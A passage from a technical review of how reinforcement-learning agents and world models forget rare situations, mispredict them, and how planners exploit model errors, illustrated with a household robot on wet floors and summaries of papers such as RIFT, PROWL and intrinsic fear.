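At $d = 0$ the inputs are independent draws. At $d = 0.99$ the network sees inputs from a band a tenth as wide as the full range, until the band jumps somewhere else. The band's movement makes up for its narrowness, so each part of the range is equally common overall. The long-run distribution of inputs is the same at every $d$, and only their order differs.

The researchers trained small networks with 50 hidden units either online, on one input at a time, or on a batch of 50 inputs per step, all drawn around the current centre. At the end of the stream, they measured the mean squared error on independent inputs from the whole range.

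With independent inputs, the online network had a much higher error than Liu and colleagues' own linear model, which refits all past data. The batch network did about as well as the linear model, so a network of this size could learn the function. When inputs were highly correlated, both networks' errors grew, while the linear model's error stayed very low. The linear model learned from the same kind of stream, so its low error suggests that the data still contained enough information to learn the function. The batch network's error grew even though it trained on 50 examples per step, because all 50 came from the same narrow band.

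Liu and colleagues present these errors only as curves averaged over many runs. They also measured error over the whole range rather than separately for each part, so the result doesn't show directly that the networks were worst on the inputs they had gone longest without seeing. Still, forgetting is the most plausible explanation for the rise, because the function and the long-run mix of inputs were both fixed. This means a network can forget even a situation that isn't rare overall, if it goes long enough without seeing it.

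### Losing skills that the agent cannot yet reach

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, also from 2024, studies how an agent's own lack of skill keeps it from encountering some situations. It uses the term "state coverage gap" for cases where a pre-trained agent handles the later states of a new task well but can't yet reach them because it doesn't know how to behave in the earlier ones.

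The two-state example described earlier has a single parameter, $\theta$. In the first state, the agent moves to the second with probability $\theta$ and earns 1 when it does. If it stays in the first state, it earns nothing. In the second state, it earns 1 for each step it stays and loses 1 if it leaves. The same parameter sets the probability of staying there, $2|\theta - 0.5|$. (The paper's text and its figure caption assign different formulas to this example, but the caption's version reproduces the published results.)

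Pre-training in the second state leaves the agent with $\theta = 0$, which makes it stay there every time. Fine-tuning then starts it in the first state, where it can't move unless $\theta$ increases. Increasing $\theta$ also makes it less likely to stay in the second state once it arrives. Gradient steps stop at $\theta = 0.11$, where the expected discounted reward is 2.22. At $\theta = 1$ the agent would behave perfectly in both states and collect 10, but increasing $\theta$ from 0.11 to 1 lowers the reward at first. As with the two-weight predictor, training doesn't find the solution that works in both situations.

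The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. Its pre-trained policy could already do the last two tasks, but forgot both during fine-tuning, while it learned the first two. Its success rate on the final task fell to zero within 100,000 steps, even though the policy still gave high probability to the correct actions in some states. Partial forgetting was therefore enough to make the arm fail the task. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. When the agent also kept practising its old responses on stored states, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

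Changing the order of the tasks tested the explanation. When the familiar tasks came first, the arm used its old skills from the start, and ordinary fine-tuning preserved them about as well as the methods designed to prevent forgetting. Larger networks did not consistently reduce forgetting, which is further evidence that limited capacity was not the main problem.

In another test, the early and late tasks were the same except that the researchers added a constant to every observation in the early ones. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 or 10 caused complete forgetting. Even with the largest shift, which made the two sets of observations very different, the network didn't form separate features for them.

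Agents playing the video games Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack also lost skills. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on the later rooms got worse at them while it learned the earlier ones. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when it reached the later rooms again, but never regained its original success rate.

In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent had learned by imitating an expert program, but small errors in its imitation meant that it rarely got past the first level, a problem the paper calls an "imperfect cloning gap". The agent scored over 5,000 points before fine-tuning and 647 afterwards, below the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. With a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, it scored 10,588. The total score doesn't show where in the game the agent lost its skill, so the researchers also tested agents from the point where the expert program had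 entered level 4. Agents with protection against forgetting did better there too.

These results all come from policies, so they don't measure how quickly a world model would forget. But a world model that trains only on newly collected steps has the same gap in its data.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) also found that the choice of training states matters in language models. Nie compared a model trained intensively on a fixed set of worked answers with a second model that practised on its own partial answers, using the first as its teacher. By Nie's main measure, the text the two models generated had drifted almost equally far from the original model's, but the first model kept 83% of its scores on two unrelated tests while the second kept 95%. Nie deliberately made the first model's training harsh enough to cause forgetting, so the choice of states may not explain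 the whole difference.

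## Why rare situations can be predicted badly when nothing has been forgotten

Suppose an engineer shuffles everything the household robot has ever recorded and trains a new predictor on it from scratch. Wet-floor steps are now spread evenly through training, so there are no long runs of dry-floor steps in which interference can build up. The new predictor can still predict badly on wet floors. The recordings may contain too few skids, the network may be too limited to fit both kinds of floor, or it may predict as if the floor were dry even when its input indicates a wet one.

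Rarity alone doesn't guarantee a large error. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, trained a navigation policy on about 500 hours of street-walking videos. They scored each episode separately for how unusual its combination of objects and movement was and for how badly the policy planned in it, because rare and difficult episodes overlap only partly. A robot that crosses a red carpet once a year probably predicts it well, since it behaves like other carpets. Wet tiles are harder to predict because they resemble dry tiles but behave differently.

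### Too few examples

Suppose the robot's stopping distance on wet tiles varies from one stop to the next with a standard deviation of 20 cm, for reasons its sensors don't pick up. An average over $n$ stops misses the true mean by about $20/\sqrt{n}$ cm. The error is about 10 cm for four skids, but would be about 0.2 cm for 10,000 dry stops with the same variation. Training on each skid a thousand times doesn't reduce this error, because the average of the four skids doesn't change. Four skids also cover at most four combinations of speed and angle, so the network's predictions for all other combinations are guesses.

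*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, treats poor predictions of rare situations when nothing has been forgotten as a failure of data coverage, and separates them from errors that arise despite adequate coverage. The distinction matters because only new data, or knowledge from similar situations, can fill a gap in coverage.

*Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which some situations are far more common than others. In one, an agent in a simulated playroom must lift the object named in an instruction. Each episode draws three objects from a set of 50, with the $x$-th most common object weighted by $1/x^3$, so in a single draw the most common is 125,000 times more likely than the rarest. An agent trained in the playroom performed almost perfectly when tested on the same mix of objects, but acted correctly less than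 60% of the time with the ten rarest.

Agents trained on an even mix did substantially better in rare situations, so the networks weren't simply too small for the tasks. But the tests don't fully separate scarce data from forgetting, because the agents learned continuously and a rare object might not return for thousands of episodes. The tests also measure what an agent does rather than what it predicts. In *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy on rare situations by giving the agent a memory that keeps important rare experiences for longer. The standard agent had evidently not learned all it could from the few examples it met.

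### One model for two situations

More skids won't help a model that can't represent both floors. The simplest such model predicts a single constant $c$ for every input. Suppose the correct answer is 0 in the common situation, which makes up 99% of the data, and 1 in the rare one. The average squared error is

$$0.99\,c^2 + 0.01\,(1-c)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0.01$. The squared error on the rare situation is then $0.99^2$, or about 0.98, almost as bad as if the rare examples had never been in the data. A million more examples in the same proportions would give the same answer.

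Giving each situation equal weight moves the best constant prediction to 0.5, with an error of 0.25 in each situation. A milder correction weights each example by the inverse square root of its situation's frequency, so a rare example counts about ten times as much as a common one.

| Weighting | Best constant | Common error | Rare error | Average at the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
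| Inverse square root | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Equal weighting cuts the rare error to about a quarter, but it makes the average error 25 times larger. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of each error. If a wrong prediction on wet tiles breaks a tray of plates and one on dry tiles wastes half a second, equal weighting may be the better choice.

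Real networks have far more than one adjustable number, so they seldom have to predict one situation badly in order to predict the other well. The two-weight predictor in the previous section could fit both floors exactly. A large network has to make the same prediction for both situations, as the single constant did, mainly when its input doesn't distinguish them, for example when the robot has no moisture sensor. A larger network wouldn't help then, because 0.01 is the best prediction available from that input. The robot would need another sensor or some other clue to the state of the floor.

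### When favouring the common rule is a mistake

Such a clue might be the way the robot's wheels respond when it first touches the brakes. Suppose 99 kitchen floors are dry for every one that is wet. Bayes' rule combines these odds with the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{wet}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{dry}\mid\text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{wet})}{P(\text{dry})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{wet})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{dry})} .$$

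If the wheel response is 20 times more likely on a wet floor than on a dry one, the odds of a wet floor rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A predictor that still expects a dry floor is right about five times out of six. At a ratio of 99, wet and dry floors are equally likely. At a ratio of 1,000, the probability of a wet floor is about 91%, and expecting a dry floor is a mistake.

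Weak clues can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose two independent clues are each 20 times more likely on a wet floor than on a dry one. Seeing both is then 400 times more likely on a wet floor, and raises the probability that the floor is wet from about 1% to 80%.

A predictor trained to minimise squared error averages the outcomes for the two floors, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot stops in 0.2 m on dry tiles and 1.0 m on wet ones, and the probability of wet tiles is 17%, the ideal prediction is about 0.33 m, a distance that neither floor produces. This can look like a bias towards the common rule even though the predictor has used the evidence correctly.

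The preference can become an error in two ways. The network may give the evidence too little weight, or the frequencies in its training data may not match those where the robot works. In a restaurant kitchen where half the floors are wet, evidence that is 20 times as likely on a wet floor as on a dry one should raise the probability of a wet floor to 95%. A predictor that learned odds of 99 to 1 against wet floors would put it at 17%. A robot that avoids wet tiles causes this mismatch itself, because it collects less data on them.

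### A test that separates frequency from evidence

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, built the TailWorld benchmark to study this preference. Its 2D scenes show a disc that can collide with a movable pillar, and its 3D scenes show a sphere and a cylinder. A hidden rule sets how bouncy the collision is, how the objects' masses compare, or both. The objects look the same under every rule.

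A model first sees a calibration video of a collision under the current rule. It then sees the first half-second of a new scene with different starting positions and speeds, and predicts the next five seconds. The objects don't touch during that half-second, so they move identically under every rule, and the model can learn which rule applies only from the calibration video. For each scene, the benchmark also contains two correct continuations, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that is common in training. If a prediction is closer to the second, the model has probably defaulted to the common rule.

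Xiao and colleagues varied the training frequencies separately from the evidence in the calibration video. Rare rules always supplied 5% of the training samples, while the researchers sampled the common rule equally often, four times as often or sixteen times as often. The expected number of rare examples stayed constant, so a worse result at higher ratios couldn't come from having fewer of them. At sixteen to one, the common rule supplied 80% of the samples and the other rules shared 15%, down from 90% at equal sampling, so the model also saw less variety. The researchers changed the evidence by either cutting the video 0.6 seconds after the first collision or showing all six seconds.

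RIFT, the paper's own method, had the smallest position errors. The table gives the distance in metres between predicted and true positions, both averaged over the whole prediction and at the last frame.

| Method | 2D average | 2D last frame | 3D average | 3D last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MaNGO | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| GEPS | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
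| NCF | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

MaNGO, GEPS and NCF are earlier methods for adapting a predictor to new dynamics. Cosmos-Predict2.5 is a general video model that wasn't trained on these scenes, so its poor result is unsurprising. RIFT wasn't best on every measure, as GEPS predicted total momentum better in two dimensions and kinetic energy slightly better in three.

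These scores measure how well the methods transfer a rule to a new starting state, and they don't isolate errors on rare rules. More direct evidence of bias comes from plotted trajectories for a rare rule, in which MaNGO's objects moved after the collision much as they would have under the common rule. The trajectories illustrate the fault well, but they are weak support for the paper's sweeping title. In tests of RIFT itself, the error at every training ratio was much lower with even the short video than with no video, and it stayed low throughout with the full video. This is expected, because nothing else in the scene reveals the rule.

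### How RIFT limits the influence of frequency

RIFT keeps what it knows about motion in general apart from the rule of the current scene. If $p_t$ holds the objects' positions at step $t$ and $v_t$ is how far they moved since the step before, its prediction for the next positions is

$$p_t + v_t + b_t + A_t z .$$

The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity. The vector $z$ is the rule, which stays fixed for the whole scene. A neural network computes the correction $b_t$ and the matrix $A_t$ from the objects' recent motion and surroundings. The matrix describes how each part of the rule would affect motion in the current state. Because the prediction is linear in $z$, each step of the calibration video gives a linear equation for $z$, and RIFT solves these equations together.

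A short video may leave parts of $z$ undetermined. RIFT therefore keeps a reference vector $z_e$ for every training environment $e$. Starting from each reference, it looks for a nearby $z$ that explains the video, and computes a cost $E_e$ that combines the remaining mismatch with the distance from the reference. It then picks the environment with the lowest value of

$$E_e - \tau \log n_e ,$$

where $n_e$ is the number of times that environment appeared in training and $\tau$ sets how much this number counts. A rare environment $\ell$ beats a common one $h$ when

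$$E_h - E_\ell > \tau \log\frac{n_h}{n_\ell} .$$

This has the same form as the wet-floor calculation. If the costs were exact negative log-likelihoods, $\tau = 1$ would reproduce Bayes' rule for odds of 99 to 1, and the rare rule would be selected only if the evidence favoured it by more than 99 to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the threshold would be about 10 to 1, and at $\tau = 0$ any evidence favouring the rare rule would be enough. Lowering $\tau$ therefore makes false alarms more likely. For example, if the evidence favoured the wet-floor rule by 20 to 1, that rule would be selected at $\tau = 0.5$, although the floor would still be dry 83% of the time if the training odds were right.

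An engineer can change $\tau$ without retraining the network, which would be useful for a robot that moves from a house to a restaurant. The threshold also grows slowly as a robot keeps learning. Ten times more dry-floor data raises it by only $2.3\,\tau$.

It is less clear how much of RIFT's accuracy comes from this correction. When Xiao and colleagues compared versions of the system with parts removed, they did not test the frequency term. They tested the set of references, the combining of neighbouring time steps, and the step that adjusts a reference vector to fit the video, and errors rose most without the adjustment step. The setting of $\tau$ mattered less when the system had the full video, as Bayes' rule would predict for strong evidence.

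RIFT also needs training data divided into environments, each with a known, constant rule. TailWorld's data is divided this way, as are the pendulum recordings on which RIFT had the lowest error among the methods tested. For the household robot's logs, a person or program would first have to mark where one rule stopped and another began.

### Giving rare errors more weight

Reweighting the loss is simpler, because it changes only how much each example counts. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) used it for an agent that plays a small grid game. The agent must carry a message to a goal while avoiding an enemy, and a written manual identifies each character. Early in training, the agent rarely won, so its world model had few wins to learn from. Later it won most games, and defeats became scarce in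 the replay buffer.

Nguyen and Lee grouped episodes by total reward, which gave three classes, and multiplied the prediction loss for each class $c$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N_c}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes in the buffer and $N_c$ the number in that class. A class that makes up 1% of the buffer gets a weight of 10, which raises its share of the total weight to about 9%. The weights adjust automatically as wins replace defeats. They apply to the model's predictions of reward and of whether the game continues, but not to the part of the loss that trains it to predict the next internal state.

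On games with new combinations of characters and roles, the agent scored 1.16 on average, against 0.62 for the best version of an earlier method that also learned from expert demonstrations. The higher score doesn't show that the weighting works, because the system also read the manual in a new way and included several other changes, and the paper reports no test without the weights.

Another of its results shows that weighting can't help with situations that have no training examples. In one stage of the game, the training set contained a single combination of movements, with one character chasing, one fleeing and one standing still. The agent won 96.6% of test games with that combination but only 51.6% when the characters moved in combinations that weren't in the training set.

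Weighting also distorts probabilities. If wet floors make up 1% of the data, inverse-square-root weights change the effective odds against a wet floor from 99:1 to about 10:1. Given evidence that favours a wet floor by 20:1, a predictor trained with these weights would put the probability of a wet floor at 67% instead of the correct 17%. That may be acceptable as a safety margin, but it would mislead anyone who used the number as a probability.

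The classes are also hard to choose. Sorting episodes by total reward works in a game where every defeat lowers the score. For the household robot, it would put an episode with a broken plate in a rare class, including all its steps on dry floor, and treat a skid that broke nothing as an ordinary delivery.

*M4World* (2026) takes balancing further in a model that generates driving videos. Some of the objects it needs to depict appear in fewer than five clips. For each of these objects, the developers fine-tuned the model on half rare clips and half ordinary driving. They warn that updating every parameter on so few clips can still make the model's videos less varied and weaken its control over other parts of the scene. A small update to a limited set of parameters took a few hundred iterations and preserved the original model's control of object position, weather and lighting, so the model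 had to learn only what was new about the object from the rare clips.

### Searching for transitions that the predictor gets wrong

When the data contain too few examples, the agent can collect more. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a second policy to find situations that a world model predicts badly. The world model has about 1.3 billion parameters and generates video of Minecraft from a player's actions. They first trained it on recordings of people looking for caves.

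The adversarial policy plays the real game while the world model predicts the outcome of the same actions, and the policy earns a reward for the mismatch between the prediction and the real outcome. The worst cases go into a buffer that prioritises errors the model hasn't yet corrected. The model trains on equal parts of these cases and the original recordings, then the policy searches again for new mistakes.

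A policy rewarded only for prediction errors may find useless ones, so its objective includes a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - c\,\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the adversary's choice of actions differs from that of a reference policy that plays more like a person, and $c$ sets how heavily this difference is penalised. With $c = 0.5$, the adversary learned to swing the camera about roughly twice as fast as it did under stronger penalties. This kept the prediction error high, but the model learned little from it that was useful elsewhere. Setting $c$ to 1.0 or 1.5 prevented this behaviour.

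The main comparison is with a model that had the same amount of extra training, but on games played by the reference policy. Güzel and colleagues tested both on 300 clips of people doing three tasks that neither model had trained on. Motion error measures how differently the image moves in the predicted and real videos, and latent error measures how much their compressed representations differ.

| | Before extra training | Extra training on ordinary play | PROWL |
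|---|---|---|---|
| Motion error, all clips | 28.16 | 25.61 | 24.60 |
| Motion error, hardest 10% | 37.14 | 31.56 | 29.38 |
| Latent error, all clips | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Latent error, hardest 10% | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |

Ordinary play accounts for about 70% of the reduction in motion error, both overall and on the hardest clips. The adversary adds a modest benefit in these runs. Its lead over ordinary play in motion error grows from 4% on all clips to 7% on the hardest tenth, but its lead in latent error shrinks from 2.5% to 1.6%, so whether it helps most where prediction is hardest depends on the measure used.

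On 27 combinations of actions that appeared neither in the human recordings nor in the reference policy's games, PROWL's motion error was 9.1% lower than that of the model trained on ordinary play. It also improved slightly on held-out cave clips, so learning from the failures hadn't damaged the original skill. However, each setting had only one training run, and different tests used different settings of the method. All the experiments took place in Minecraft, where mistakes do no physical damage.

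### Choosing an experiment before running it

PROWL finds errors by acting and comparing the result with the prediction. A robot with a limited number of trials benefits from knowing beforehand which action will teach it most. The predictor's estimate of its own uncertainty could guide this choice, but a network's uncertainty estimates are least reliable in places it has seldom visited. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on video as a second check on the predictor.

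Video is useful here because it doesn't have to come with a record of the actions that produced it, and such video is much more plentiful than robot data. The method works as follows:

1. The video model proposes several states that could plausibly follow the current one.
2. An inverse model infers which action would lead to each proposed state.
3. The predictor takes each inferred action and predicts its outcome.
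4. The robot carries out the action whose predicted outcome differs most from the proposed state, then trains on what happened.

The inverse model uses only the features that reveal the action, such as the position of the robot's arm. This makes its task easier than the predictor's, especially when data are scarce. In a small grid world, the inverse model stayed accurate as the number of objects grew, while the predictor quickly got worse.

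The grid-world data also contained many simple movements and few interactions with objects. Random selection seldom picked the interactions, while the verifier picked them more often. The predictor trained on the verifier's selections was about as accurate as one trained on examples chosen by an oracle with access to the true prediction errors in advance.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks with the smallest data budget, the method's prediction error was 11% to 21% lower than with the better of two standard approaches, one based on uncertainty and the other on recent learning progress. Liu, Feng and colleagues report that the predictor needed about half as much data overall. In a setting with new objects and interactions, policies refined with the predictor performed about 22% better. The method mostly chose from trajectories that other policies had already produced, so the experiments provide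 little evidence about the risks of carrying out the chosen actions on a real machine. It is also slower than the other approaches because it needs three model evaluations for each candidate.

The theoretical argument for the inverse model assumes that the robot's motion depends only on its previous motion and its action, not on the rest of the scene. Wet floors would test this assumption, because the same brake command produces a longer slide on wet tiles. Given a video of that slide, an inverse model trained on dry floors might infer that the robot hadn't braked. The predictor would also predict that a robot that doesn't brake keeps moving, so the method would detect no disagreement.

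## How forgetting leads to wrong actions

If the household robot's predictor has forgotten how wet tiles behave, this does no harm until the robot acts on a prediction about them. The error can then lead to a wrong action in two ways. A small error can grow as the robot predicts further ahead, or the robot can choose a course of action because the predictor overestimates how well it will turn out. Both can also happen when the predictor never learned the situation, and much of the evidence comes from such models.

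### Errors that grow over an imagined sequence

When a planner imagines several steps, it feeds each predicted state back into the predictor to get the next one. Suppose the predictor's error on any one step is at most $\epsilon$, and the real dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$ per step. If $E_k$ is the distance between the imagined and true states after $k$ steps, the next step carries the old error forward and adds a new one:

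$$E_{k+1} \le L\,E_k + \epsilon .$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives

$$E_k \le \epsilon\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}\big).$$

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this bound, and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves a version in which $L$ describes the learned model instead of the real dynamics. After 15 steps, the bound is about $5\epsilon$ for $L = 0.8$, $15\epsilon$ for $L = 1$ and $72\epsilon$ for $L = 1.2$.

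The value of $L$ depends on the machine and its task. A robot that coasts to a stop tends to shrink small differences in speed, whereas a stack of plates that starts to tip magnifies small differences in angle. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) measured long-range errors on simulated and real systems. The system's dynamics affected the size and shape of these errors more than how they collected data or trained the model.

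$\epsilon$ must cover every state and action in the imagined sequence, including rare ones. A low average error over the robot's past driving doesn't guarantee that. If one wet tile causes a bad prediction at the second of 15 steps and $L = 1.2$, the error can be about 11 times larger by the last step, even if the predictor makes no further mistakes.

The error then affects the predicted return, because the agent calculates rewards from the imagined states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error in the return can grow with the square of the planning horizon, so planning three times as far ahead can make it about nine times larger. Many agents therefore imagine only a few steps at a time, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

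Another common safeguard is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that this feedback corrects the model's drift. Replanning works as long as the robot can still recover. A robot that drives onto wet tiles at full speed will soon observe that it is sliding, but no new plan can stop it in time.

### Plans that rely on the predictor's mistakes

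Suppose the robot can deliver a tray through the dry hallway or save eight seconds by crossing the wet kitchen. It needs 1.0 m to stop on wet tiles, but its predictor has forgotten this and predicts 0.2 m, the stopping distance on dry tiles. The planner correctly finds the route with the best predicted return, which is now the kitchen.

If the model instead exaggerates the danger of wet tiles, the robot avoids them, and the mistake may never show up in the training error. Slides from ICML, a machine-learning conference, describe a model that correctly predicts that an agent can reach one dollar but wrongly predicts that it can't reach a trophy. The agent plans for the dollar and gets it, so the training error is zero.

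Comparing many plans makes over-optimism more likely. If 300 plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted returns are independent and bell-shaped, the plan that looks best is overrated on average by almost three standard deviations of those errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a search can concentrate on errors that are rare in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how the search leads the model into states that it has rarely or never seen, where its errors are large and accumulate from there.

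*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an extreme case in a game based on Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on random play, then trained a controller entirely inside that model. The controller learned to move in a way that sometimes stopped the model's monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed, which wasn't possible in the real game.

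The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The temperature sets how much randomness the model adds when it generates the next state.

| Temperature | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, where the model was least random, the controller survived almost to the time limit inside the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but scores at the best setting still varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies that exploit the model usually fail because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

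Searching for longer can also make a plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested DINO-WM, a published world model, on 148 problems that required finding a way through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated this. The plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although its predicted score kept improving. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from at least one round had solved.

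The model's own predictions gave almost no sign that a plan would fail. The predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance, and the predicted final states looked realistic. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the same restriction left the share at 16%, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

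Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. In the two-room task, some position labels in the training data didn't match the images, and the bad plans exploited this mismatch. Fine-tuning on corrected labels raised success to 82%. Tian and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the model unchanged. A small network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success from 39% to 76%.

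Stronger optimisation doesn't always make the problem worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted returns with the returns a simulated agent then received. Every planner was too optimistic by a similar amount, 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The paper attributes the optimism mainly to how its value estimates were trained, and finds no evidence that its method, which combines gradients with sampling, exploits the model more than sampling alone. However, all the planners searched for high predicted returns, so they may all have exploited the model to some extent.

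Agents that train a policy on imagined steps can learn bad habits from the predictor's mistakes. Many adjust the estimated value of a real state towards the value of the state that the predictor says will follow. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, argue that this misleads the policy when the predicted state is wrong. For example, if the predictor wrongly says that a robot will stay standing after braking late on wet tiles, the high value of that imagined state makes late braking look good. The researchers tested four ways of learning from imagined steps, three of which made this adjustment, and the results supported their explanation.

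### How one forgotten situation limits safe planning

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. The paper proves that any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. This holds even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies.

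Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The model and the real environment can't disagree about two policies by more than $g$ in each direction if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

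$$H = \frac{(1+g) + \sqrt{(1-g)^2 + 4g/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $g = 1$, which is the largest reward for a single step, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ has a safe horizon of 11 steps. If the model forgets wet tiles and its error there rises to 0.5, the safe horizon falls to 2.4 steps, even if its error everywhere else is still at most 0.01.

This limit is for the worst case, and a robot that considers only dry routes could plan much further ahead without trouble. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot whose speed varies continuously.

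### An agent that keeps forgetting the edge

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) gives the classic example of forgetting that leads to repeated accidents. Its agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the value of each action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, but doesn't predict next states. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so forgetting can change its behaviour without any planning in between.

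In the game Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and each episode starts between 0.25 and 0.75. Every turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and earns a reward of $s$. If the player moves past either end, they fall off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

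The DQN quickly learns to avoid falling. With further training, however, its policy collapses into moving right from every position, and it falls again. This happens because it stops collecting falls once it avoids the edge, and the old ones drop out of its replay buffer. In the remaining data, higher positions earn more, and there is no evidence that this trend ends at the edge. After another fall, the network learns about the edge again, and the cycle can repeat.

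A large penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the falls. Lipton and colleagues argue that keeping all past data and sampling them uniformly only delays the problem, since falls become an ever smaller share of the data. In Cart-Pole, a DQN learning to balance a pole on a moving cart also kept failing, eventually at a constant rate. The researchers warn that a robot barber could face similar incentives, because its reward rises as the shave gets closer, until the blade cuts the customer.

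Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network $F(s)$ that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. Whenever the agent falls, the algorithm copies the last few states into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. Each training batch for $F$ takes half its states from each buffer, however rarely the agent now falls. The danger buffer can keep every example because catastrophes are infrequent.

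The DQN then trains towards a lower target whenever an action leads somewhere dangerous. The paper writes this target without a discount factor:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $Q$ is the DQN's value estimate and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$. On the hill, Lipton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 40 and marked the last five steps before a fall as dangerous. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

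Such a large penalty could make an agent too cautious, so the paper gives an upper bound on the reward lost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy without the penalty spends at most a fraction $\rho$ of its time in danger states. If $F$ is accurate, the best policy under the penalty earns at most $\lambda\rho$ less reward per step on average. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.04. With the same $\lambda$ and $\rho = 0.025$, the bound is 1, the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. This could matter on the hill, where the highest rewards are right beside the edge.

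In Cart-Pole, a five-step warning sometimes came too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended it to 20 steps. Intrinsic fear raised the agent's score on three Atari games, but in one of these, Seaquest, the agent lost lives about as often as before.

Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training the DQN on the falls more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They suggest that the agent needs the wider danger zone. This makes sense, because replaying a fall directly changes only the value of the final step, and the warning has to spread to earlier positions through further updates. The fear network learns directly that all five states before a fall are dangerous. But the paper reports the comparison in a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence against replaying rare experiences in general.

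Intrinsic fear also requires the agent to have some accidents first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* by giving the agent a few examples of dangerous behaviour and penalising it when its own behaviour looks similar.

### When the predictor remembers but the policy forgets

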